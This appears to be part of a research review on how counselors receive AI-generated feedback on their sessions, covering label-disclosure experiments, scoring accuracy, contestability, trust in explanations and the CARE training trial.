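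- **Whose judgment the machine competes with.** In another of Logg's experiments, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Feedback on a session nearly always competes with the counselor's own view of it.
- **Expertise.** Logg and colleagues compared 301 laypeople with 70 national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm. An experienced counselor who dismisses an AI report might dismiss a supervisor's comments as well.
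- **A known track record.** Reanalyzing data on medical care, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, found that people preferred a human only when human and AI had performed equally well in the past. They preferred the AI when they knew it was better.
- **The chance to adjust the output.** Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report three further forecasting studies. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

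Unlike counseling, all of these tasks involve predictions or estimates, mostly with a correct answer that can be looked up later. The human advisers in Logg's experiments were also mostly anonymous strangers. A supervisor who has trained counselors for 20 years has more authority, so a preference for algorithms over strangers is weak evidence of how counselors would weigh an AI report against hers.

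### A field experiment with real feedback

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied feedback on real conversations and used the full four-group design. At the call center of a large financial company in Asia, 265 employees phoned people who had fallen behind on loan payments. The employees were about 20 years old and still on probation. Every day for a month, they received feedback similar to what AI tools send counselors: an email containing transcripts of the previous day's calls, with mistakes highlighted and better wording suggested.

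Either software or an experienced manager reviewed five calls per employee per day to find mistakes. The email attributed the feedback to "the AI feedback system" or to "a manager", regardless of which had found the mistakes. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Labeled AI | Labeled human | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
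| Software | 11,212 | 11,882 | −5.6% |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 | −4.7% |
| Effect of AI writing | +12.2% | +13.3% | |

Across the pooled groups, AI-written feedback raised collections by 12.9% and the AI label lowered them by 5.4%. If the company had compared only AI feedback disclosed as AI with human feedback disclosed as human, it would have seen a 6.9% gain and missed the loss from the label.

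The software pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with about 11 for the managers, and suggested more corrections per mistake. But the managers were in a hurry, each reviewing about 110 calls a day. The software may have less of an advantage over a supervisor who listens to one whole session and then discusses it for an hour.

The label affected learning as well as opinion. Tong and colleagues counted how many of each employee's first-week mistakes no longer appeared in the fourth week. Among employees whose feedback came from the software, the average was 18.4 for those who believed a manager had written it and 14.1 for those who knew the software had.

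A survey after the experiment suggests two reasons the label did harm. Employees who saw the AI label trusted the quality of the feedback less, by about 0.8 points, and were more afraid that AI would replace them, by about 2.5 points. Tong and colleagues treat both reactions as psychological bias, which seems hasty. The employees had never received AI feedback before and couldn't know that this system was good, and the paper cites a report that a quarter of call-center operators were considering replacing staff with AI. The content also affected trust far more than the label did. Feedback written by the software raised trust by 4.7 points on the same scale, about six times as much as the label lowered it.

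The label had a clear negative effect on employees who had been at the company for up to three months, but no statistically clear effect on those who had been there for four months or more. Tong and colleagues think that longer-serving staff have contacts who make them feel safer. However, nobody in the sample had been there longer than seven months, and splitting 265 people into four groups leaves each estimate imprecise. The results are therefore weak evidence that the label wouldn't affect a therapist with 20 years' experience.

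### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly find that people rate feedback lower when they think AI wrote it, but it is much less certain whether they also use it less.

*Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (2026), an experiment on performance feedback at work with 192 participants, reports the largest recent effects. The disclosed source was a human, AI, AI with human refinement, or a human with AI refinement. The source explained 14% of the variance in willingness to correct the mistake, 17% in openness to asking the supervisor for help and 21% in the perceived relationship with the supervisor. Participants responded worst to feedback entirely from AI, and about as well to human feedback refined by AI as to purely human feedback. The study measured stated reactions and did not record whether anyone corrected a mistake.

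Teachers react similarly. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mertens and others that randomly assigned source labels to AI-written messages. Teachers rated the messages labeled as AI less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the one labeled as a teacher's.

Jacobsen and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany one of 30 messages about a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. An expert, a fellow student or GPT-4 had written each message, and the trainees had to guess which. Those who received a GPT-4 message rated it about 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale if they thought a fellow student had written it than if they recognized it as AI. But only the quality of the message predicted how many of its suggestions the trainees adopted in their revision, not who had written it, whether they had guessed correctly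 or how they had rated it.

The study tested resistance too indirectly for that to be reassuring. The trainees formed their own beliefs about who wrote the message, so some may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked it. The analysis of adopted suggestions covers only 160 people. Participants were also instructed to implement the suggestions and not their own ideas, so they did not have the option of rejecting the suggestions, as a resistant counselor would.

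In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computer science students had two text sessions with the same human tutor, whom the researchers presented once as a person and once as AI. No difference in the ratings remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a sample this small can only detect large effects. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them and found its encouragement artificial. Some also said that a human tutor made them anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

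Vu and colleagues also review older experiments, with mixed results. In one series, students trusted the provider of AI-labeled feedback more, while students in another study gave higher ratings to a grader labeled human. In a 2009 experiment, some students who thought a computer had assessed their essays dismissed its praise because they assumed it praised everyone. If counselors think the same way, an AI report's list of strengths will do little to soften its criticism.

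Two studies outside professional feedback give some indication of the size of the effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated empathic messages under randomly assigned authorship labels. The label had an effect on rated quality of 0.04 (partial eta squared, a measure of explained variance), compared with 0.31 for actual authorship. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), 349 people rated how credible the online treatment would be with each kind of feedback before it began. Of these, 74% found human feedback more credible, and the average gap across all raters was 0.72 standard deviations. Despite this difference in expectations, clients' symptoms were later comparable, regardless of which source their feedback came from or which they believed it came from.

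### What is missing for counselors

No published experiment appears to have randomly labeled feedback on practicing counselors' own sessions as human or AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 sources and describes no such experiment with trainees either. The closest study, *Can AI Technologies Support Clinical Supervision?* (2025), compares supervision from ChatGPT with supervision from humans, but the texts differed, so a preference for one could reflect its quality. In *Medical students’ perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* (2025), students gave AI feedback on a simulated consultation a median trustworthiness rating of 4 out of 6, and its advice on what to do next a 5. The study had no comparison group that believed a human had written the feedback, so it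 can't show whether the AI label lowered these ratings.

One reason no one has run this experiment may be that it requires misleading counselors about who judged their work. Judging from the other studies, the AI label probably lowers counselors' ratings of feedback somewhat, and it probably matters more for praise and encouragement than for a count of open questions. The call center study suggests that the label can also reduce learning, at least among beginners who fear for their jobs. It is less clear whether this holds for counselors. Debt collection has a script and a daily total, but good counseling has neither, so counselors have more room to disagree with the software and less chance of finding out that they were wrong.

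The label's meaning has also changed. The call-center staff were encountering AI feedback for the first time, whereas many therapists now use generative AI at work. Familiarity could reduce the penalty, or increase it if counselors have learned that chatbots often make things up.

Even if an experiment clearly showed that the AI label lowers acceptance, it would not show whether prejudice was the cause. A counselor may discount a tool's feedback because she knows its weaknesses, and the experiment would record both her caution and prejudice as effects of the label.

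### Whether to tell counselors that AI wrote the feedback

The most productive employees in the call center received AI feedback that they believed a manager had written. The deception was worth about 670 units of local currency per person per day. A clinic could also try sending out the software's comments under a supervisor's name.

Hiding that feedback comes from AI may raise acceptance, but it deceives the counselor being assessed, and Tong and colleagues accept that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them. It would also make counselors worse at using the feedback. A counselor who knows that software wrote her report can check the parts that software tends to get wrong. If she thinks her supervisor wrote it, she has less reason to check, so any rise in acceptance would include incorrect comments.

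Disguising AI feedback would also damage trust in human feedback. Once counselors learn that their clinic does this, they have grounds to doubt every comment, including those their supervisor wrote. The trainee teachers in Jacobsen's study mistook 45 of 177 human-written messages for AI. Vu and colleagues cite research in which merely suspecting AI involvement made people find messages less supportive. A similar problem arises when clients suspect that their counselor is using AI.

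Disclosing that feedback comes from AI makes it less effective, but only to a limited extent. If the reduction is about 5.6%, as it was for AI-written feedback in the call center, then AI feedback has to be about 6% better than the human feedback it replaces before disclosed use is an improvement. No one has measured that margin in counseling. The required margin may often be smaller, because many counselors currently get no feedback on their real sessions.

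Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to established staff and human feedback to newcomers. In counseling, that would leave all the training to supervisors, who are already short of time. Sending the AI reports to supervisors first, as the Kenyan program does, is more practical. The workplace experiment with mixed sources suggests that people would accept feedback that has passed through a supervisor more readily than a report from AI alone. The arrangement is honest only if the supervisor says that software was involved and has judged the comments herself, because signing reports unread would repeat the call center's deception.

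## Opaque scores, errors and the chance to challenge them

A counselor who knows that software wrote her report can be wary of it, but she still needs a way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. If the report rates her empathy at 2 out of 5 for a session she remembers as warm, and nothing in it connects the score to anything she said, she can accept or ignore the score but has no basis for judging it.

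### What the counselor can't see

Some scores, such as the reflection-to-question ratio, are easy to explain because they are one number divided by another, and a tool can show both. Empathy ratings have no such formula. Older software learned to predict them from sessions that people had rated, using a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A language model can add written reasons, but those may come after the scoring, as in Kamaleddin and colleagues' system.

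The counselor also needs to know which utterances drove a score. The report that Flemotomos and colleagues tested partly meets this need with a labeled timeline. But the timeline merges simple and complex reflections, so a counselor who reads that only 33% of her reflections were complex can't tell which ones the software counted as complex.

The software usually has no information about the client beyond the recording or transcript it scores. Cardozo and colleagues had their two practitioners and GPT-4.1 fill in a 21-item checklist on whether the facilitator had followed the program. One item covers waiting until the end of the session to tell the adolescent about their level of risk, which facilitators are supposed to do when the risk is severe. Scoring that item requires first judging how severe the risk was. Disagreements clustered in the checklist's sections on risk and on the adolescent's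 confidence about changing. Cardozo and colleagues also point out that facilitators adapt to reserved adolescents, which makes a checklist score harder to interpret whether a person or a machine fills it in.

Simple counts have the same problem. A counselor who asked eight closed questions because her client had mentioned a stockpile of pills gets the same low score as one who asked them out of habit.

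### Deference and doubt in the CORE-MI study

The Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing (CORE-MI) was an early scoring system that its developers call the first of its kind for psychotherapy. It was the model for the feedback tool in the survey by Kleine and colleagues, but the counselors who tried CORE-MI received scores on their own work.

Two papers report how 21 counselors, 10 novices and 11 experienced, reacted to feedback from CORE-MI. Each held a ten-minute session with a person playing a client. CORE-MI scored the recording, and the counselor opened the report on a website. The report gave ratings for empathy and general supportiveness and compared behaviors that fit motivational interviewing, such as reflections, with behaviors that don't, such as unrequested advice. It also combined these into an overall fidelity score and showed the recording, colored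 by speaker.

Imel, Pace and colleagues (2019), in *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing*, report that all participants found the system easy to use and were satisfied with their feedback. Of those who responded, 83% said the feedback matched their own view of their performance, and 90% said they were likely to use it in practice. A few of the 21 participants probably skipped the question about whether the feedback matched their view, since 17 of 21 would be 81% and 18 would be 86%.

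A counselor's agreement with a score is also weak evidence that the score is accurate, because a counselor who overrates herself will think an inflated score is accurate and a correct one is unfair. And when the counselors said they intended to use the tool, they had just spent ten minutes with an actor, and a bad score had no consequences.

*It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) describes more mixed reactions in its interviews. Ten participants praised the clean layout, but some had trouble understanding the measures. The reports prompted 18 participants to reflect on their use of particular techniques, nine on how well they had done and seven on what to improve. Everyone could imagine using CORE-MI in supervision, especially to guide conversations between trainees and supervisors, and many wanted to follow their scores over time.

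Novices tended to accept the evaluation because they thought it was objective, while experienced counselors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own impression. The interviews included about ten people from each group, too few to estimate how common either reaction is. The difference is plausible, though, because novices have few sessions to compare a score with. It is unclear which group reacted better, since the experienced counselors may have spotted real errors or may have discounted good advice, as the national security professionals did in Logg's experiment.

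The paper takes its title from a participant's remark, "It's hard to argue with a computer." In Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?*, Tad Hirsch, a design professor who led the study, recalls the remark as one explanation for the high trust that therapists expressed. So people can also defer to an opaque score. A trainee who can't see how the software scored her has no basis for disputing the result, and if she also thinks software is impartial, she will probably assume the mistake is hers.

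That impression of objectivity is only partly correct. According to Northeastern University, the team had psychology experts label about 300,000 statements from 356 counseling sessions, and CORE-MI learned from those labels, so its score predicts what such experts would have decided. Fatigue or a grudge against the counselor doesn't affect the score, but the experts' labeling habits do, including any bad ones they shared. Hirsch warned that the system makes mistakes and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with it.

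Supervisors can also defer to the software. *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* (Peavy, Klipsch and colleagues, 2024) describes focus groups at a Seattle clinic that was trying out the Lyssn platform. Supervisors there found it hard to give feedback to counselors who were doing badly and thought the software's "objective" information would make it easier. That is understandable, but these counselors have the most to lose from a wrong score, and a supervisor who is relieved to have the software's support may be less likely to question it.

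Developers of these systems had a stake in the results. Lyssn co-founders Imel and David Atkins worked on both CORE-MI papers, and a third co-founder, Shrikanth Narayanan, worked on the 2019 paper. Flemotomos and colleagues disclose Atkins's and Narayanan's shares in the company, and Magill and colleagues discuss the CORE-MI study as part of Lyssn's research. Some of Peavy's coauthors also work at Lyssn. These ties don't make the figures false, but volunteers testing a developer's prototype may judge it more kindly than counselors whose clinic has bought the finished product.

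Participants' doubts therefore deserve more weight than their praise. Four of the 21 worried that workplaces could misuse the tool, and the abstract of *It's Hard To Argue With A Computer* lists surveillance and reliability among the paper's main themes. Even a perfectly accurate score would not remove the worry about employers.

### Why a mostly accurate tool still annoys people

Northeastern's article puts CORE-MI's accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert. Even at that accuracy, a counselor could find the labels on her own transcript full of mistakes if the tool is looking for something uncommon.

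Suppose 100 out of 1,000 counselor utterances are complex reflections. The tool finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 other utterances.

| | Flagged as complex reflection | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other utterances | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The tool labels 93.5% of the 1,000 utterances correctly. It finds four out of five complex reflections and wrongly flags only 5% of the other utterances, but only 80 of its 125 flags (64%) are right. In a session with 100 counselor utterances, a counselor who checks the flags to see what she did well will find 12 or 13, of which four or five are wrong.

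So many flags are wrong because most utterances are not complex reflections. The tool wrongly flags 5% of those 900 utterances, which adds 45 false flags to the 80 correct ones. If half the utterances were complex reflections, the same tool would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 25, so 94% of its flags would be right. A tool that flagged nothing, like GPT-4.1 in Cardozo's sample, would still classify 90% of the original 1,000 utterances correctly.

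Real tools have had similar error rates. Can, Marín and colleagues (2016), in *It sounds like a natural language processing approach to detecting counselor reflections*, trained software on 57 sessions from three clinical trials. The software found 93% of reflections, simple or complex, and correctly left 90% of other utterances unflagged. If a fifth of a counselor's utterances are reflections, it would produce 186 correct flags and 80 wrong ones per 1,000 utterances, so 30% of its flags would be wrong. Today's models are much better at language, but the same calculation applies to their remaining errors.

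The counselor is also likely to resent the 20 missed reflections more than the 45 wrong flags. A wrong flag makes the tool look foolish because it credits her with a skill she didn't show, but a miss denies her credit for something she remembers doing, perhaps the best moment of the session.

Errors partly cancel out when the tool adds up its labels. In the example, it gets 65 labels wrong, but its total of 125 is only 25 too high. If it had missed 20 reflections and wrongly flagged 20 other utterances, its total would have been correct. This is partly why software tends to do better on whole sessions than on single utterances. *Revisión sistemática del aprendizaje automático para la evaluación y feedback* found this pattern in a review of 52 studies on automated scoring.

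This makes it hard for developers to decide how much a report should show. The individual labels are the tool's weakest part, and a counselor who sees them may reject a session total that is roughly right. But if the report shows only totals, she can't detect one that is badly wrong.

### Contestability

Hirsch and colleagues proposed in 2017 that designers should make systems that evaluate people contestable, and used a feedback tool for therapists as their example. A score is contestable if the counselor can trace it to what she said, dispute it and have it corrected. An explanation alone at most lets her trace the score. If it convinces her that the software was wrong, she still has no way to have the score corrected.

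In the earlier session with 12 questions and 9 reflections, the software mistook the three complex reflections for closed questions, so the report shows a reflection-to-question ratio of 0.40 and no complex reflections. An explanation might read, "You asked more than twice as many questions as you offered reflections." This follows from the labels, but it doesn't help because the labels are wrong.

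If the counselor can challenge the report, she opens the list of closed questions and finds "This wasn't your choice?" She plays the audio, hears her voice rise at the end and sees how the mistake happened. She marks this utterance and two others as complex reflections. Her supervisor listens to all three, agrees about two and decides that the third was a question. When the software recalculates, her ratio of reflections to questions rises from 0.40 to 0.62, and her share of complex reflections rises from zero to 25%. She has also learned that her tentative reflections can sound like questions, which may be more useful to her than the score.

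In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argue for contestability in professional work generally, with software that advises doctors as their main example. They argue that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability because it keeps professionals actively engaged with a system. They also think design alone isn't enough and that institutions need rules for continuing to question a system's output. For a counselor, this would mean knowing who decides a dispute, how soon, and whether the old score stays on file.

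The Lyssn report that Peavy and colleagues describe links each speaking turn to its place in the transcript and shows the code the software assigned. Counselors and supervisors can also attach comments to a moment in the recording. They can therefore trace a score and record an objection, but Peavy and colleagues don't mention any way for a comment to change a code or a score.

Corrections raise another problem, because someone has to decide who is right. Cardozo's checklist yielded 42 ratings over two sessions. GPT-4.1 differed from one certified practitioner on 13 of them and from the other on six, and the two practitioners differed from each other on nine. If a facilitator had appealed every rating, the outcome would have depended heavily on which practitioner heard the appeal. A clinic may have to accept that some labels have no right answer and leave them out of the score.

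Self-interest can also bias the corrections. Suppose the counselor in the illustrative example successfully disputes all 20 missed reflections but doesn't mention the 45 unearned ones. The number of wrong labels falls from 65 to 45, but her total rises from 125 to 145. The true number is 100, so her session score becomes less accurate. A supervisor can limit this by checking a random sample of undisputed labels. That takes time, though checking ten short clips is far quicker than coding a session.

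Counselors could check their scores more easily if they knew which ones were most likely to be wrong. Lyssn's *Predicting MI fidelity like a human* acknowledges that some measures are harder than others for both people and software to score, and promises to tell users which ones. A warning that about a third of the flags for complex reflections are wrong would give a counselor good reason to check those flags and not the ones for open questions. It would also make it easier for a novice to challenge a score.

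### Trusting the output, distrusting the arrangement

Whether counselors would use such functions depends partly on what they are suspicious of. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 American psychotherapists between January and May 2025. They define trust as the belief that a system is reliable, competent, transparent and responsive in a given situation, and distrust as the expectation of harm, manipulation or misuse. They treat these as separate judgments, so a therapist can have plenty of both. For example, she may think the transcript is accurate and also expect the vendor or an insurer to exploit it.

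One participant's trust in an AI note-taking program depended on being able to delete the transcript afterward. He said he would become distrustful if the company removed that function, which he described as a premium feature. Another was happy to brainstorm with AI but didn't want it to record sessions, because she didn't fully understand how it gathered and stored the information. Better scoring would not have changed either person's mind. Such concerns may partly explain why knowledge of AI had so little effect on intention in Kleine's survey, since a counselor can know how a model works without knowing who can read the transcript.

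The therapists mostly trusted themselves. They felt comfortable as long as they could write the prompts, review the output and delete what they didn't want, which Kuang and colleagues call the "hand on the wheel" rule. They were less comfortable when clients or junior colleagues used the same tools. With AI feedback, the software instead reviews the therapist, and often someone else decides when it runs. A right to dispute and correct scores would give therapists back some of the control that made these participants comfortable.

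The study is limited evidence on feedback tools because its participants talked mainly about notes, worksheets and brainstorming, and only one had considered using AI as a kind of supervisor. It also didn't test whether the therapists were as good at catching AI errors as they believed, and they may have missed some without noticing.

One of them, thinking of a client whom ChatGPT had advised to apologize to his roommate, suspected that people take a challenge from AI more easily because there is nobody to be angry with. If the same is true of counselors, they could find criticism from AI easier to accept, including criticism that is wrong.

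### Checking claims against the raw data

In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) tested TheraTrack, a tool whose summaries therapists can easily check. It summarizes what clients write between sessions, such as mood logs and journal entries, and links the summaries to the original entries. Therapists can also ask a chat assistant what a statement is based on. Of the 14 therapists who tried it, eight reported strong trust in the summaries and six reported moderate trust.

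They came to trust the summaries in different ways. Those who began as skeptics compared the summaries with the charts and the client's own entries. One worried about the connections the AI drew and liked being able to ask what information it had used, so that she could agree or disagree on clinical grounds. Others trusted the summaries from the start because they looked detailed and professional, and the link to the data reinforced that trust.

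The skeptics' approach is better because their trust depended on what they found. For the more trusting therapists, the link seems to have served partly as reassurance. Wang and colleagues write that participants found it hard to imagine TheraTrack making things up, since its statements led back to the client's data. But an AI summary can cite a real journal entry and still misrepresent it, and a therapist who trusts the link without opening it is no better protected against such errors than one who has no link.

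Checking also takes effort. Eleven of the 14 strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload, yet several described extra work when a summary stressed something they hadn't noticed. They had to consider why it differed from their own reading without assuming that either was wrong. That is good practice, but a counselor with a full caseload will often skip it.

These results probably apply only partly to feedback tools. The therapists said they trusted the software largely because the stakes were low, since it organized homework and they made the decisions. A report on a therapist's own skill feels riskier to her, and she will probably look harder for errors in a low score than in a high one. But she was in the session, so she can check a label against her memory as well as the transcript.

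Wang and colleagues measured how much therapists trusted the summaries but not how many incorrect summaries they caught, so the study can't show whether the links improved anyone's judgment.

### Whether explanations improve judgment or only confidence

People say they want explanations of AI output. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey in which 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. But greater trust is an improvement only if the output is trustworthy.

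Take again the 100 AI comments of which 80 are sound, this time with invented results for three versions of a tool:

| | Sound comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 78 | 4 | 82 | 94 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 80 to 96 without improving her decisions. The informative one barely changes how much she accepts, but she makes 14 more correct decisions. The persuasive version would probably score higher in a survey on trust and look better to a vendor that tracks acceptance. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong.

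Some experiments with doctors and nurses have varied whether the software's recommendations were correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes one in which clinicians who received explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who received none. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

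Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations had mixed effects. They often raised trust in systems that worked well and lowered it in systems that made many errors, as they should, but in some studies they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The review found more consistent evidence that clinicians who trusted AI more accepted more of its recommendations, and that their performance dropped substantially when the recommendations were wrong.

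Senior clinicians trusted the software less than their juniors did, a pattern similar to the one in the CORE-MI interviews. Seniors usually perform better, and juniors had more to gain from the software, so clinicians as a group seemed to trust it about as much as they should. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one. If the same is true of counselors, the veterans who questioned CORE-MI may have been right to be more skeptical in general but wrong about which scores to reject.

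There is little evidence on why explanations help or fail. In an earlier version of the review, only five studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three measures, a researcher who sees performance improve can't tell whether people trusted the right advice more or happened to follow a good system more often.

Experience with a system's errors doesn't reliably correct misplaced trust either. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI's suggestions. They could see how patients fared with and without a treatment, but no one had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. The paper suggests that they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing its mistakes, but they saw the true result next to each prediction, whereas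 the physicians had to work out from a series of cases that the AI was misleading them.

Counselors are in a harder position than either group because no later result shows them whether a reflection was complex or an empathy rating was too low. The closest substitute is a second listener. A trainee could review a few of her early reports with her supervisor, who has labeled the same ten utterances without seeing the software's labels. She can rely on the tool a little more if all three agree, and any disagreement between the supervisor and the software shows her an error, or at least a disputed case, before she starts taking the score for granted.

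## Criticism, professional identity and the counselor's own voice

A counselor can replay the recording, find that the software was right, and still resent the report. Counselors work with their own warmth, patience and way of talking, so the skill that the software scores is also part of how they see themselves. An empathy score of 2 out of 5 sounds like a judgment of their character, even though the software has only classified sentences.

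### Therapists' opinion of their own skill

Criticism also often surprises counselors. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked 129 psychiatrists, psychologists, counselors, social workers and family therapists in private practice to compare their skills with those of similarly qualified colleagues. On average, they rated themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter chose the 90th or higher, and nobody chose below the 50th.

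Only 26% of the 500 people contacted replied. The top 26% of any group average the 87th percentile, so the people who replied could truly average the 80th, but only if nearly all of them were highly skilled. The question may also have pushed answers up a little by giving 75% as an example of "above average", and 75 was the most common answer.

The respondents also believed that 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse. Nearly half said none got worse. In research on routine care that Walfish and colleagues cite, about a third of clients improved and 8% got worse. In another study they cite, therapists identified only one of the 40 clients who ended treatment worse off than they began. Nobody checked how the respondents' own clients fared, but the estimates are hard to believe for the group as a whole.

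An average counselor who thinks she is at the 80th percentile will find an accurate report insulting. It is more comfortable for her to conclude that the software is bad than that she has overrated herself. Walfish and colleagues suggest that a flattering self-image may help therapists stay motivated with very difficult clients. If so, a tool that corrects that self-image also removes a source of motivation.

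Feedback can make people worse at their task. In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results from earlier research on feedback. On average it improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They argue that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and tends to harm when it directs attention to the self. A counselor can change what she does after hearing "When he mentioned his brother, you asked for a date," but "You lack empathy" mainly gives her something to worry about. This probably matters more in counseling than in most work, because a counselor who is monitoring how caring she sounds pays less attention to the client.

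### The CARE trial

The best experiment on AI feedback and novice counselors tested CARE, a training website developed at Stanford University. The counselor exchanges text messages with a simulated client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second, smaller model comments on each of her replies. The comments name strengths or points to improve, give reasons and offer an alternative reply. She sees them only after she has written and sent her own.

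In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with less than a year of counseling experience. Each chatted with one simulated client for 10 minutes, a second for 20 and a third for 10. A randomly chosen half could read AI feedback during the second chat, while the other half practiced without it. Nobody had feedback in the third chat.

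Software then labeled the replies in the first and last chats by kind. The table shows how much each kind's share of replies changed, in percentage points, with effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's d) in parentheses. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Kind of reply | Practice only | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52)* | +5.4 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.72)* |
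| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32)* | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36)* | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39)* | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The last column matters most because it compares the two randomized groups. Feedback clearly affected empathy. Reflections and questions improved in the group with feedback, but not reliably more than in the group without it, so the trial doesn't establish that feedback caused those gains. Both groups made fewer poor suggestions, probably because the simulated clients had instructions to resist advice.

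Much of the difference in empathy comes from the practice-only group getting worse. Louie and colleagues think the third client, who was less open about feelings, led participants to ask fact-finding questions rather than show empathy. That may explain the decline but not the difference between the groups, since everyone met the same clients in the same order.

The measure is a bigger concern because the scoring software was trained mainly on the same annotated conversations as the feedback model. Participants may therefore have learned, in part, to write responses that this software scores highly. Experts labeled only about a tenth of the transcripts, and the 75-minute trial involved no real clients.

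The practice-only group became more confident in listening, reflecting feelings and asking open questions (d = 0.44), while its empathy scores fell. The feedback group's confidence barely changed (d = 0.14), although the difference between the groups was not significant. In both groups, the weakest performers tended to overrate themselves the most. Novices who practice without feedback could easily think they have improved.

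### Constant correction and the "generic text counselor"

Most participants liked the feedback. On five-point scales, they rated it 4.1 for being constructive and helpful, and rated their comfort in receiving it 4.4. Seventy-two percent thought it was ready for counselors in training. The practice-only group gave its ratings after a brief look at feedback on the final chat.

The complaints come from a closer analysis of 16 people in the group that received AI feedback, half of whom had rated it moderately helpful at best. One received suggestions on six of seven replies and concluded that nothing would ever be right for this AI. Another was upset to read the same advice repeatedly. A third noticed that one comment advised against an open question and the next recommended one.

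Each comment addressed a specific reply and suggested better wording, as Kluger and DeNisi's theory recommends. But six in a row still added up to a judgment of the counselor, so careful wording can't fully make up for the number of comments.

Some participants had good reasons to reject the advice, so their refusals shouldn't be put down to wounded pride. One received feedback that she had assumed the client's feelings, when the client had just described them. Another had asked an indirect question on purpose, hoping the client would bring up drugs himself. A participant with experience in addiction work thought the tool focused so much on empathy that it missed a possible danger to children, a situation in which the participant would have called child protection services.

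The participant with six corrections also described a different discomfort. They had written a complex reflection and thought it was fine, then read the AI's version and found it more rounded. "But still like that is me, right?" the participant said, and feared becoming "a generic text counselor". But they also credited the tool with a question that got a stuck conversation moving, so they found its alternative replies both useful and threatening.

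The fear is plausible. CARE's feedback favors a client-centered style that explores feelings before offering solutions. After the last chat, 48% of the practice-only group named giving suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 14% of the feedback group. In about 20 minutes, the tool had apparently changed people's idea of good counseling. Training is meant to do this, and human teachers do it too, but a supervisor influences a few dozen trainees, while a popular tool can push thousands toward the same phrases. Louie and colleagues didn't test whether participants' replies became more alike. Similar worries about authenticity arise on crisis lines, where software proposes replies before the counselor has written her own.

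For a beginner, though, "my own voice" may be mostly habit. A counselor who gives advice too early will also experience correction as a loss of style. She can find out whether it was style or habit by trying the suggested approach in her own words for a few weeks and seeing whether clients open up more.

### AI feedback beside feedback from peers

CARE was received less warmly in a real classroom. *AI-Augmented Psychotherapy Education*, by Louie, Converse and colleagues, followed 29 first-year doctoral students in clinical psychology for 16 weeks from September 2024. In the first course, students recorded ten-minute role-plays with one another. The instructors made uploading the recordings for AI feedback optional after strong objections, many of them about privacy, and only nine students compared the two sources of feedback.

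| Rating by nine students | AI feedback | Peer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive and helpful (0–4) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Helped recognize areas to improve (1–6) | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Comfortable receiving it (1–6) | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Only the first two of the three differences are statistically significant. These were the students most willing to try the tool, so the rest of the class would probably have rated it lower. They were fairly comfortable with AI feedback but found it less useful.

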